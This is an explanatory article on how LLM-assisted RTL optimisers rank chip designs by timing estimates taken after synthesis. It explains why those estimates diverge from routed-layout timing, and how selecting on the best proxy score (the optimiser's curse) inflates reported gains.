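# When AI-optimised chip designs improve the timing estimate but not the chip

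## From hardware code to a timing figure

A digital chip consists of logic gates and the metal wires between them. Each gate is a small group of transistors that computes an elementary function such as AND or NOT. At each tick of a clock signal, the circuit stores one set of results and starts on the next. Engineers now usually write RTL (register-transfer level) code rather than drawing circuits gate by gate. The code, most often in the language Verilog, specifies what the circuit computes in each clock cycle. A chain of programs then turns it into the pattern of shapes that a factory prints on silicon. Engineers usually judge the result on power, performance and area (PPA), meaning how much power the circuit draws, how fast its clock can run and how much silicon it covers.

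The same function can be written in RTL code in many ways, some of which lead to better circuits than others. Optimisers exploit this. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) lists two, RTLRewriter and Dr. RTL, in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites the code in response to measurements. Such a program tries more versions than anyone could carry through to a finished chip, so it ranks them by a quick estimate made partway along the chain from code to chip. The estimate leaves out some of what determines the finished chip's speed, so a rewrite can improve the estimate and leave the chip as slow as before, or slower.

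### An 8-bit adder, stage by stage

The first example in Schoeberl's *Introduction to Chip Design Using Open-Source Tools* (2026) is an 8-bit adder, which takes about a dozen lines of Verilog and is small enough to follow from start to finish. On each clock tick, two registers capture the input numbers and a third captures the sum of the two numbers stored on the previous tick. A register is a row of flip-flops, each of which holds one bit from one tick to the next. Schoeberl puts registers on both sides of the addition so that a timing program can work out how fast the clock can run.

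At this stage the code specifies what the circuit computes and what storage it uses, which is three eight-bit registers, or 24 flip-flops. The designer has also chosen a clock period of 20 nanoseconds. Nothing else has been decided. The plus sign in the code does not determine which gates do the adding, and a simulation of RTL code includes no gate delays. The simulation can check that the sums are right, and it takes seconds to check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

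In the next step, logic synthesis, the open-source tool Yosys translates the code into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gate layouts for one manufacturing process, in this case SKY130, a 130-nanometre technology with openly available design data. Schoeberl's adder becomes 60 cells, of which 24 are the flip-flops and 36 do the arithmetic. The library lists the delay of each cell from every input to every output, and a timing program can add these delays up. But the gates have no positions yet, so the wires between them have no lengths. Any delay figure at this point either includes an estimate for the wires or leaves them out, and it is based on the assumption that the clock reaches every flip-flop at the same moment. Synthesis also takes seconds for a circuit of this size.

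After synthesis, place-and-route tools choose the outline of the block, set the cells in rows, build the network that distributes the clock and draw the wires. Cornell's *ECE 6745 Lab 7*, a course exercise, takes students through this stage by hand, using commercial software to lay out a 4-bit adder. They set the outline so that cells fill 70 per cent of it, place the cells, route the wires, and then have the tool calculate the resistance and capacitance of every wire, a step called extraction. The tool also writes out a new netlist because layout programs may swap or resize gates, so the circuit that engineers time after layout may differ slightly from the one that synthesis produced.

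Final timing analysis uses the new netlist and the extracted wires. It is part of sign-off, the last round of checks before manufacture. In Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, another set of teaching materials, sign-off begins with extraction, timing and a check on voltage drop in the supply wires. Later checks compare the layout's shapes with the factory's rules and the drawn circuit with the netlist. The factory receives a file of shapes and sends back chips months later.

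Schoeberl's adder goes from code to that file in 74 automatic steps, which take about a minute. Larger blocks take much longer. His next example, a 16-bit counter with a bus interface in an outline of roughly 2.8 by 1.8 millimetres, took 15 minutes on his laptop with the tools running natively and two hours inside a software container. For whole chips, the OpenROAD project, which wrote many of the open-source layout tools, set itself a limit of 24 hours without human help. Because full runs can be slow, Cornell's *ECE 5745 Section 3* advises students with larger designs to consider running synthesis alone, for "some rough early intuition on area and timing". Optimisers also run synthesis alone, but they use the result to choose between designs.

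### When a path is fast enough

The program that produces the delay figure does static timing analysis: it computes the delay of every path through the circuit from models of the gates and wires, without simulating any particular input. A typical path starts at one flip-flop, runs through some gates and ends at another flip-flop. The signal has one clock period to make the trip, which gives the setup condition:

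$$T_{\text{clock}} \;\ge\; t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{logic}} + t_{\text{setup}} + t_{\text{skew}} + t_{\text{margin}}$$

The register delay is the time that the first flip-flop needs to put out its new bit after the tick. The logic delay covers the gates on the way and the wires between them. The setup time is how long the bit must hold steady at the second flip-flop before the next tick. Skew, in this form of the condition, is the amount by which the clock reaches the second flip-flop earlier than the first, since an early tick there shortens the time available. The margin is a reserve that designers add for irregularities in the clock and for whatever the models miss. (A companion check, for hold time, makes sure that a new bit does not arrive too early. It does not limit the clock rate in the same way.)

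Slack is the time to spare, the left side minus the right side. As an invented example, suppose the clock period is 1.00 nanosecond and a path needs 0.10 for the register, 0.75 for the logic, 0.05 for setup, 0.04 for skew and 0.05 for margin. The sum is 0.99, so the slack is 0.01 nanoseconds. If the wires then turn out to add 0.06 to the logic delay, an increase of 8 per cent, the slack becomes −0.05 and the circuit fails at that clock rate.

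The critical path is the path with the least slack, and it limits the clock speed of the whole circuit, so speeding up any other path doesn't let the clock run faster. In a simple adder, the critical path usually follows the carry. The adder is a row of one-bit units, each of which adds two input bits and the carry from the unit before, as in pencil-and-paper addition. The top bit of the sum may therefore not be final until a carry has travelled all the way from the lowest unit. When the carry path is critical, Harvey Mudd College's course notes recommend a version of the one-bit unit that is faster from carry-in to carry-out but slower elsewhere.

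Most timing reports include two summary figures. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the largest violation in the circuit, and total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of the violations over all path endpoints. If the endpoints have slacks of −0.05, −0.02 and +0.10 nanoseconds, WNS is −0.05 and TNS is −0.07. WNS shows how much longer the clock period would have to be (here 1.05 nanoseconds instead of 1.00), while TNS roughly indicates how widespread the violations are.

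### The search loop

An optimiser proposes a piece of RTL code, a simulator tests whether the code still computes the right function, and a synthesis tool and a timing program score it. The optimiser then uses the score to make its next proposal, and the cycle repeats. *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, June 2026) describes a clear example from Huawei's research laboratories.

In RTLScout, a language model writes the design in Spire, a hardware language embedded in Python, and a compiler turns this into Verilog. Verilator checks the Verilog for errors and simulates it against a testbench, a prepared set of inputs with known answers. Yosys then synthesises the design, and OpenROAD does the timing analysis. OpenROAD can also place and route, but RTLScout uses only its timing program. The model receives the test result, the area, delay and power, the worst timing path and the best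 score so far, then tries again, for up to 30 steps per run. A small pool keeps the best designs from finished runs. Each new run starts either afresh or from a design in the pool, with better-scoring designs more likely to be chosen. Later runs also receive written notes on what worked and what failed.

Arnold and colleagues' main test circuit is a 16-bit floating-point multiplier whose starting version has a delay of 1,530 picoseconds. Twelve runs aimed at reducing delay cut this to 1,134 picoseconds in 136 minutes. The system then swapped in adders and multipliers from a library of classical designs, using 180 synthesis runs per candidate, and put the best results through a long gate-level optimisation. The fastest final design had a delay of 949 picoseconds, 38 per cent less than the starting version, and the smallest had 34 per cent less area. The whole campaign used about 313 processor-core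 hours and cost 65 dollars, most of it for the language model.

All these figures date from just after synthesis. Arnold and colleagues say so, and they report no placed or routed version of any design. They also time the circuits at only the typical corner, where a corner is one combination of manufacturing quality, voltage and temperature. Even at this stage, the measured delay depends on how synthesis is run. The designs from the model's own runs had a best delay of 1,134 picoseconds inside the loop, but 1,073 picoseconds when the researchers synthesised them again at a fixed set of target delays.

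The tests of correctness were much more thorough. Each candidate had to pass about 18.9 million input pairs, and the researchers simulated every multiplier design on the final area-delay front, gate by gate, on all 2<sup>32</sup> possible pairs. Exhaustive simulation is impossible for several larger circuits, so they tested those on samples of a million inputs or more. For most of a separate set of small benchmark circuits, they used an equivalence check, a formal proof that two circuits compute the same function. So there is good reason to believe that the fast multiplier multiplies correctly, but the published results include no direct evidence of how fast it would be as a layout.

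The loop stops at synthesis because synthesis is faster than layout. If each of the twelve runs used all its steps, two at a time, a step took about 45 seconds, including the time the language model spent writing. One layout per step might still be practical for a multiplier, but other searches are far larger. *AutoPPA* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pieces of RTL code 50 times each to learn which kinds of rewrite help, and synthesised the results to compare area, delay and power. At a minute per layout, the time that Schoeberl's tiny adder needs, laying out those five million versions would take one machine more than nine years.

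### The proxy, the target and the ladder between them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to track it less well once someone selects on it, because selection favours whatever raises the measure, whether or not it also serves the goal. In hardware search, the optimiser uses a proxy score that takes little compute, the delay reported after synthesis. The target metric is the performance of the routed design and finally of the silicon.

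The proxy gain is the improvement over the starting design as the proxy measures it, and the layout gain is the improvement after place and route. The shortfall is the proxy gain minus the layout gain. RTLScout's 38 per cent is a proxy gain. If the fastest multiplier turned out 25 per cent faster than the starting design after routing, the shortfall would be 13 percentage points, but nobody has published the real figure. The search budget is the number of candidates the optimiser scores before it returns the best one.

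A timing figure means little unless the reader knows which stage of the design flow produced it. *A comparative study of adders* reports delays for adders of 8 to 64 bits both after synthesis and after place and route, and compares the designs using the netlist from the layout. *FormalRTL* (2026) also goes as far as placement and routing, where circuits from a language model's code were typically larger and slower than those from engineers' hand-optimised code. One of the circuits was a 16-bit multiplier, but this result does not conflict with RTLScout's success after synthesis, because FormalRTL aimed for provably correct code rather than speed and used a different cell library and baseline. For the same reasons, it does not show that layout removed a gain.

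A timing figure calculated after routing is more accurate than earlier estimates, but it still comes from a model of the silicon. It uses the actual wire shapes from the layout, but takes the wires' resistance and capacitance, and the gate delays, from tables for typical or extreme manufacturing conditions. Cornell's exercise analyses one set of typical conditions at 25 degrees Celsius, while chips from a real production run vary. A slide from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) describes an early test wafer, with an adder among its circuits, that engineers made to check the design software's speed predictions, which turned out to be inaccurate.

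mattvenn (2022), in *Measuring the speed of optimised hardware adders*, planned a similar test for the open-source tools. The idea is to put one bit of an adder into a ring oscillator, a loop of inverting gates in which a signal chases itself round. The loop slows down by the delay of the adder bit, and a counter on the chip can measure that. The write-up sets out the design and some simulations but contains no measurements from finished chips.

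Much of the research on RTL optimisers uses research kits that no factory makes chips from. RTLScout uses ASAP7, a predictive model of a 7-nanometre process, and AutoPPA uses FreePDK, a generic 45-nanometre kit. As they stand, those designs can be checked as far as a routed layout but not on a manufactured chip.

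## Why timing after synthesis differs from timing after layout

A timing program does the same calculation after synthesis as after layout, but with different inputs. After layout, it uses the extracted wires, the final gates and the real clock network. After synthesis, it has to use assumptions about all three. Some of these assumptions are too optimistic for almost every design. Others fit one style of circuit much better than another, which can lead to the wrong candidate being ranked first.

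### Wire estimates before layout

The simplest assumption is that wires take no time. Technology mapping, the part of synthesis that chooses library cells for an abstract network of logic operations, often works this way. In the delay-driven method that Pan, Lan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Physically Aware Synthesis Revisited*, the delay D at a gate n is the latest arrival among the gates that feed it, plus the delay d of the gate itself:

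$$D(n) = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{inputs}(n)} D(i) + d(n)$$

The formula has no term for wires, so a mapper that minimises it favours few, fast gates in series, however far apart they end up.

A wire-load model is a statistical table that stands in for the wires missing before layout. It gives a typical wire for each fan-out, the number of gate inputs that one output drives. Synthesis tools use such models when they optimise gates, according to *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency* (Chhabria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Every connection with three receivers gets the same wire, whether the layout puts the receivers side by side or at opposite ends of the block. The table can be right on average but wrong for the few wires that limit the clock. Designs with long critical wires then look faster than they are, and compact designs may look slower.

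Physically aware synthesis goes further by making a trial placement. Pan and colleagues trace attempts to combine placement with synthesis back to the 1990s. Their program, PigMAP, assigns rough positions to abstract logic operations before choosing cells, then uses the distances to guide the choice. On benchmark circuits in the ASAP7 research kit, this cut the delay after routing by 14 per cent compared with OpenROAD's standard scripts, but increased power by 6 per cent. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025), a survey, describes another method, DDPAS, in which a small learned model predicts the slack after routing and the synthesis program uses that prediction to guide its search.

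A trial placement is still an estimate. *LevelSyn* (2026) criticises PigMAP and its successor for relying on fast placement programs that often give inaccurate positions. Even with good positions, the tool has to estimate the route. Chhabria and colleagues list two common estimates: half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the pins, and a Steiner tree, a short branching route that joins them.

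### Why long wires are slow

A wire has resistance and capacitance along its whole length, and the charge for the far end has to flow through all the resistance before it. The Elmore delay is the standard approximation. It divides the wire into N short pieces and multiplies the capacitance of each piece by the total resistance between that piece and the source:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \sum_{j=1}^{i} R_j$$

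Take a uniform wire of length L, with resistance r and capacitance c per unit of length. Each piece then has resistance rL/N and capacitance cL/N, and the sum is

$$T = \frac{rL}{N}\cdot\frac{cL}{N}\cdot\frac{N(N+1)}{2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{rc\,L^2}{2} \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

Doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the capacitance, so the delay quadruples. A real connection also has a gate at the start, with output resistance R<sub>d</sub>, and gate inputs at the end, with capacitance C<sub>load</sub>. Including them gives

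$$T = R_d\,(cL + C_{\text{load}}) + rL\left(\frac{cL}{2} + C_{\text{load}}\right)$$

*Wires* (2005), an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, works through an example for a 180-nanometre process. A small gate with a resistance of 3,000 ohms drives a nearby load of 25 femtofarads in 75 picoseconds. Adding one millimetre of thin wire between them, with a resistance of 344 ohms and a capacitance of 160 femtofarads, raises the delay to 591 picoseconds. About 480 of the extra 516 picoseconds come from the gate charging the wire, and 36 from the wire's own resistance. The part of the delay that grows with the square of the wire's length is about 26 picoseconds at one millimetre, without the resistance of the contacts at each end, but reaches 102 at two millimetres and 410 at four. It matters most for long wires driven by strong gates.

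A timing estimate that ignores wires favours some adder designs over others. A simple adder passes the carry from each bit to the next, so its critical wires can be short. Faster adders use fewer gates in series by sending signals across many bit positions at once, and the estimate leaves out the delay of the long wires this requires.

### How much of the critical path is wire

In *CU-3D*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed to build circuits on two stacked dies, and they made ordinary flat layouts of five designs for comparison. For each routed layout, they added up the delays on the 20 paths with the least slack and calculated the shares due to cells and wires. The last column below converts those shares into picoseconds of wire delay per 100 picoseconds of cell delay.

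| Design (flat layout, after routing) | Wire share of path delay | Wire delay per 100 ps of cell delay |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 13.7% | 16 ps |
| s35932 | 21.8% | 28 ps |
| Mini | 24.6% | 33 ps |
| Rocket | 36.0% | 56 ps |
| Ariane133 | 61.9% | 162 ps |

AES is an encryption circuit, Rocket is a processor core, and Ariane133 is a processor with 133 macros, which are large pre-built blocks that typically hold memory. No single percentage added to the cell delay would be about right for all five circuits. But a search compares versions of the same circuit, for which the right percentages may be closer together.

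The shares also understate how much delay the wires cause. Timing programs look up a gate's delay in a table according to the load it drives, and that load includes the wire's capacitance. The time a gate spends charging a wire therefore counts as cell delay. In the MIT example, such a report would assign about 36 of the 591 picoseconds, or 6 per cent, to the wire, although the wire causes 87 per cent of the delay. The size of the understatement in Wang and colleagues' layouts depends on how long the critical wires are and how strong the gates driving them are.

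### Fan-out

A gate that drives many inputs has more capacitance to charge, and it needs longer wires because the inputs can't all be next to it. A timing report after synthesis normally includes the capacitance of the inputs but only an estimate of the wires. Cruder scores that count gates or logic levels leave out both.

Parallel prefix adders are a good test because they come in many forms. They compute all the carries in a branching network, which needs 6 levels of logic for 64 bits, compared with 63 in a simple adder. In *Cross-layer Optimization for High Speed Adders*, Ma, Roy and colleagues (2018) generated hundreds of thousands of prefix adders, all with the minimum number of levels. The smallest 64-bit network had 185 nodes with a fan-out limit of 32, and 244 nodes with a limit of 4. The 185-node network would rank higher on a score based on levels and size.

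They then took samples through synthesis, placement and routing with a 32-nanometre library. Adders with more nodes tended to use more power, as expected, but with many exceptions. Delays varied widely in both the low-fan-out and high-fan-out groups, and many designs from the two groups fell in the same range. A simple model using size, maximum fan-out and two tool settings predicted area and power well, but not delay. Adding up the fan-outs along each path improved the delay prediction only moderately.

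*Fast Prefix Adders for Non-Uniform Input Arrival Times* (2014) analyses the delay from high fan-out in theory. One fast construction for n inputs has gates on a critical path with a fan-out of at least √n. Spreading the load over duplicate gates, each with a fan-out of 2, adds about log<sub>2</sub> n gate delays to a path, plus a smaller term. For 64 inputs, the fan-out is at least 8 and the duplicate gates add at least six gate delays, where six is the full depth of a minimum-depth prefix network.

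### Detours around congestion

A router has a limited number of tracks for wires on each metal layer. Where too many connections need the same area, some have to go round it or move to another layer. Large macros also block routes. A timing estimate without wires leaves out this congestion, and a wire-load model ignores where it occurs. Both therefore favour designs that bring many signals together in one place, such as wide multiplexers and crossbars.

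Chhabria and colleagues give an example from a 45-nanometre processor layout. One connection had to get past two macros, and the finished wire was 30 per cent longer than the direct distance along the horizontal and vertical tracks. The wire had 22.5 per cent more capacitance and 71.7 per cent more resistance than estimated after global routing, which assigns each connection to regions before detailed routing fixes its exact path. Its delay differed from the estimate by 199 per cent. That estimate used actual placement and a planned route, neither of which exists at synthesis.

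Errors on single wires can cancel along a path, but congestion makes this less likely. *Critical Path Aware Timing-Driven Global Placement for Large-Scale Heterogeneous FPGAs* (2025) compares three programs' predictions of critical-path delay, made after placement, with the delay after routing. FPGAs are chips whose logic and wiring users configure after manufacture. Over seven benchmarks, the average error was 4.4 per cent for the commercial tool Vivado, 8.3 per cent for the paper's own model and 11.4 per cent for an older academic one. The paper's model was too optimistic, partly because most of its training samples came from uncongested areas, while critical paths are more likely to run through congested ones. Small errors in gate delay also added up. On one benchmark, 14 errors of 0.015 nanoseconds each made up about a quarter of the 0.8-nanosecond gap between the predicted and routed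 delays.

### Buffers and resized gates

A timing report after synthesis is based on a netlist that the layout tools will still change. *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026) lists the usual repairs after placement, which include changing the strength of gates and adding buffers. A buffer is a gate that passes on its input unchanged but with a fresh drive. When buffers break a long wire into pieces of fixed length, the delay grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square. For the MIT wire, the part of the delay that grows with the square of the length is 410 picoseconds in an unbroken four-millimetre wire, but totals 102 picoseconds in four one-millimetre pieces.

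However, the buffers add delay of their own. They also take up space among the other gates, and their contacts down to the silicon block other wires. A design with long or heavily loaded connections needs more buffers than one with short connections, and these buffers weren't in the netlist when the optimiser scored it.

The repairs can also make the layout faster than the estimate. *MasterRTL* (2023) compares results after synthesis with results after placement and reports that the layout tools improved timing considerably while increasing power and barely changing area. A poor timing figure after synthesis may therefore mean only that synthesis left easy repairs undone. How much the tools can repair depends on the design. Chhabria and colleagues gave the repair step after global routing the exact wire data from the finished layout, which no real flow could have at that point. The worst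 slack of one 12-nanometre processor improved from −0.48 to −0.24 nanoseconds because the tools now strengthened the paths that were actually critical. Densely packed designs gained less, which they attribute partly to the lack of room for larger gates and extra buffers.

### The clock tree

Before layout, timing analysis normally assumes an ideal clock, one without skew, and designers often subtract a fixed margin for uncertainty. *HYPERHEURIST* (2026), a search in which a language model rewrites RTL code and a commercial synthesis tool scores it, applies the same clock uncertainty and load models to every candidate. This prevents a candidate from scoring better because of looser settings, but the candidates' real clock trees and wires can still differ after layout.

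In the layout, the clock travels through a tree of buffers and arrives at slightly different times. Wang and colleagues write the effect on a path from flip-flop i to flip-flop j as

$$\Delta S^{\text{setup}}_{i \to j} = \delta L_j - \delta L_i$$

where δL is the change in the clock's travel time to each flip-flop and ΔS is the change in slack. If the tick reaches j 20 picoseconds later, the path into j gains 20 picoseconds and the path out of j loses 20. Clock tools do this on purpose to take time from an easy path and give it to a difficult one.

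Assuming an ideal clock makes the timing estimate most optimistic for a design whose stages are all equally tight, because no stage has spare time that could be moved to another. A design with one slow stage between two fast ones may turn out better than its estimate. Extra pipeline registers look slightly too good after synthesis. They cut a long calculation into shorter stages, with less logic between clock ticks, but every added flip-flop is another endpoint that the clock tree has to reach.

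### Coupling between neighbouring wires

Two wires that run side by side form a capacitor. *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) estimates that when a wire has neighbours on both sides, this sideways capacitance can exceed 70 per cent of the total. The sideways part counts double if the neighbours switch in the opposite direction at the same moment, and nearly disappears if they switch in the same direction. With a share of 70 per cent, the effective capacitance ranges from 0.3 to 1.7 times its value beside quiet neighbours. This factor of 5.7 agrees with the MIT lecture, which puts the possible variation in a driver's delay at five or six times.

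Nobody knows after synthesis which wires will be neighbours. *A Crosstalk-Aware Timing Prediction Method in Routing* (2024) explains that full crosstalk analysis needs routing and extraction first. A trial placement helps little, since it sets where the gates go but not which tracks the wires use. Leaving out coupling probably improves the timing estimate most for designs with wide buses, whose wires run in parallel for a long way and switch together.

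### Process, voltage and temperature

Each set of delays in a cell library holds for one corner. A search usually uses a single corner, whereas sign-off checks several. The ranking of designs can change from one corner to another because corners don't slow every part of a circuit by the same percentage. Low voltage slows transistors a great deal, for example, but hardly changes the resistance of metal wires.

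Suppose two designs both take 1,000 picoseconds under typical conditions. One has 900 picoseconds of gate delay and 100 of wire delay, and the other has 700 and 300. In a slow corner where gates take 20 per cent longer and wires take the same time, the first needs 1,180 picoseconds and the second 1,140. Timing only the typical corner therefore favours the design with more gate delay, while an estimate without wires favours the one with less. Timing a routed layout doesn't remove this error by itself. Wang and colleagues extracted the wires from finished layouts, but they timed the designs at one typical corner, 0.70 volts and 25 degrees Celsius, and left other corners to future work.

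### Errors that change the ranking

An optimiser that only has to choose between candidates doesn't need the right delay for each. It needs the right order. Call the delay after layout T and the estimate E, and divide the difference into a part b that all candidates share and a part e that belongs to one candidate:

$$T_A - T_B = (E_A + b + e_A) - (E_B + b + e_B) = (E_A - E_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Comparing the two designs' timing estimates cancels the error they share. Design A loses its lead if its remaining error exceeds design B's by more than the lead. The following invented example uses a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds.

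| Delay on the critical path (invented) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 780 ps | 850 ps |
| Estimated wires | 40 ps | 40 ps |
| **Total after synthesis** | **820 ps** | **890 ps** |
| Wires in the layout | 210 ps | 90 ps |
| Added buffers | 60 ps | 20 ps |
| **Total after layout** | **1,050 ps** | **960 ps** |

After synthesis, A is 70 picoseconds faster than B and both designs meet the clock. After layout, A is 90 picoseconds slower than B and misses the clock by 50. Layout adds 230 picoseconds to A but only 70 to B. If it added 230 to both, B would take 1,120 picoseconds and neither design would meet the clock, but A would still be the right choice.

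An error shared by both versions of a design can leave their order right but make the published improvement too large. If a rewrite cuts the estimated delay from 1,000 to 800 picoseconds, the gain is 20 per cent. If wires add another 200 picoseconds to both versions, the gain after layout is just under 17 per cent.

Studies that measure the same designs at two stages find both errors shared across designs and errors that vary between them. *MasterRTL* has the best evidence for a shared error, since its results after synthesis and after placement correlated highly and differed mostly by offsets. However, the comparison stops before routing, and it is easier to get a high correlation across different circuits than to rank nearly identical ones correctly. *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning* (2022) tested a commercial tool that consistently reported shorter delays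 before placement than after it, but the size of that gap can still vary from one design to another.

Chhabria and colleagues tested whether a simple correction could fix the wire delays estimated after global routing. They plotted the estimates against the final delays for two processor designs, each laid out with two sets of tools, and fitted a straight line to each plot. The slope varied with both the design and the tools. With OpenROAD, the estimates for one processor were mostly too low, while those for the other were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. So a correction tuned on one design can't be relied on for another, even this late in the flow.

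A large timing gain before layout can leave only a small one afterwards. Pan and colleagues found that several rounds of logic optimisation greatly reduced the pre-layout delay of an AES circuit in ASAP7. When they left those rounds out, the final delay rose only from 73 to 77 per cent of the reference value. They conclude that the critical paths before and after layout did not match well, so much of the early work went into paths that were not critical after layout.

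*PrefixRL* (2022), which trained a program by trial and error to design prefix adders, reports a complete reversal in how designs ranked. On analytical scores, computed from the adder's network without any gates, the program's designs and those of an earlier search method beat the classical ones on both delay and area. The researchers then ran all of them through physical synthesis, which sizes and buffers real gates, at 40 different target delays. The classical Sklansky adder and designs from a third search method then reached lower delays with less area than the designs that had won on analytical scores. Analytical scores are cruder than a timing report after synthesis, and the test stopped before routing, so it doesn't show how often a synthesis ranking reverses in a layout. However, it compared the kind of designs for which a reversal is most likely. Adders with different carry networks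 won't have similar wires or share most of their error, as two versions of a circuit that differ in a few lines of control logic probably would.

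## How selecting the best score enlarges the error

Two designs swap rank after layout when their estimation errors differ by more than their scores do. This is a particular risk for the winner of a search over hundreds of designs, because a candidate can reach the top if its layout will be fast, if its estimate is far too optimistic, or both. The more candidates the optimiser scores, the larger the most favourable error among them is likely to be.

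### A model with normal errors

Let V be a candidate's layout gain and X its proxy gain, both in per cent of the baseline delay. The error E is the difference between them:

$$X = V + E$$

Under these definitions, E is the shortfall. Suppose that V and E follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, that they are independent of each other, and that every candidate is a fresh draw. Only X is available during the search, so the useful quantity is the average V of all candidates with a given X. Try kX as the answer, and choose k so that the remainder, V − kX, has no correlation with the score:

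$$\operatorname{cov}(V-kX,\,X)=\operatorname{var}(V)-k\,[\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)]=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)}$$

Because V and E are normal and independent, a remainder uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, so the average layout gain at score X is kX.

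If V has a standard deviation of 3 per cent and E has one of 4 per cent, for example, k is 9/25, or 0.36. On average, 36 per cent of any proxy gain remains after layout, and the other 64 per cent is shortfall.

The size of the winning score depends on the search budget. Let m<sub>n</sub> be the average of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One draw has to land at x and the other n − 1 below it, which gives

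$$m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{\,n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the density of the distribution and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. Numerically, m<sub>n</sub> is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The proxy gains have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 per cent, so the winner's average proxy gain is 5m<sub>n</sub> and its average layout gain is 0.36 times that.

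| Candidates scored | Proxy gain of the best | Its layout gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 2.8% | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 12.5% | 4.5% | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 5.8% | 10.4 points |
| 10,000 | 19.3% | 6.9% | 12.3 points |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 3.7 points to the published figure and 1.3 points to the layout gain, so the shortfall grows even though the layout still improves. If the optimiser could select on layout gain itself, the best of 100 candidates would be 7.5 per cent faster than the baseline. Selecting on the proxy achieves 60 per cent of that gain. This percentage equals the correlation between X and V (3/5) and is the same for any number of candidates.

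These are averages. Among candidates with the same score, layout gains have a standard deviation of 2.4 per cent, so a winner with a proxy gain of 12.5 per cent still has about a 3 per cent chance of being slower than the baseline after layout.

Circuit search fits this model only roughly. If synthesis overestimates the speed of every version of a design relative to the baseline, the error has a positive mean, which adds the same amount to the shortfall at every search budget. If the average rewrite is slower than the baseline, a high score should be discounted towards that lower average instead of towards zero. The candidates are also not independent draws. RTLScout, for example, often starts a run from a design that has already scored well, and the new versions probably inherit part of its error. Selection can't act on an error that all the candidates share, so a thousand closely related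 designs may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. The two standard deviations are also unknown until someone lays out a sample of candidates.

### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimate for each option is right on average.

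The proof takes only a few lines and doesn't need normal distributions. In the version in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), adapted here to circuits, w is the design with the best score and b is the design that is really best. The score of w is at least as high as the score of b, and the layout gain of b is at least as high as that of w. Therefore

$$V_w - X_w \;\le\; V_w - X_b \;\le\; V_b - X_b$$

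The right-hand side averages zero if the estimate for b is unbiased. The left-hand side, the winner's layout gain minus its proxy gain, therefore averages zero or less, and strictly less than zero if the search has some chance of picking the wrong design. This holds even if the candidates' errors depend on each other, and for any error distribution with a finite mean. The only other condition is that the estimates are unbiased, and in circuit search they often aren't. If synthesis overestimates every candidate's gain, that bias adds to the curse.

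The optimiser's curse makes the predicted gain too high, but the choice of design may still be good, as Gelman (2026) points out in a blog post. In the normal model, the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected layout gain, so the optimiser should still pick it. The mistake is to publish a gain of 12.5 per cent when the best forecast is 4.5 per cent.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options, using estimates with a standard deviation of 1. When all three have the same true value, the average disappointment is 0.85, which is m<sub>n</sub> for three draws. Their original figures for options with different true values were too low because of a programming error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for neighbouring true values one standard deviation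 apart. At that spacing, the best option ranks first 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it ranks first 98 per cent of the time and the disappointment is 0.07. A hardware search is probably closest to the case of equal true values towards its end, when the leading candidates differ by a few picoseconds and the error determines which ranks first.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the true values vary, then ranking the options by the result. In the normal model, this multiplies every score by k, which leaves the order unchanged. The order can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose layout gains have a standard deviation of 3 per cent for both compact and long-wired adders, but the error has a standard deviation of 2 per cent for the compact style and 6 per cent for the long-wired style. A compact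 design with a proxy gain of 9 per cent then has k = 0.69 and an expected layout gain of 6.2 per cent. A long-wired design with a proxy gain of 12 per cent has k = 0.2 and an expected layout gain of 2.4 per cent, so the compact design is the better choice despite its lower score.

This correction works only if the assumed variances are about right. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out, people who know little tend to assume that true values vary more than they do, which leaves part of the bias in place. A second estimate with independent errors avoids the problem, as long as nobody uses it to choose the winner. Rerunning synthesis with a different random seed wouldn't be enough, because both runs would leave out the same wires.

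### Correlation among the best candidates

Researchers often defend a proxy by reporting its correlation with the target over a broad set of designs. But an optimiser uses the proxy to rank the best candidates, and the correlation is lower among those, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

The remainder V − kX is independent of the score, so choosing high scorers doesn't reduce its spread. It does reduce the spread of the scores themselves. If ρ is the correlation over all candidates, and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the selected group divided by their standard deviation overall, the correlation within the group is

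$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

In the top tenth of a normal distribution, the variance of the scores is 17 per cent of the full variance, so u is 0.41. A correlation of 0.6 then falls to 0.29, and in the top hundredth it falls to 0.23. With the standard deviations of 3 and 4 per cent, a candidate that leads another by one point on the proxy has the faster layout 54 per cent of the time, and one that leads by ten points has it 86 per cent of the time.

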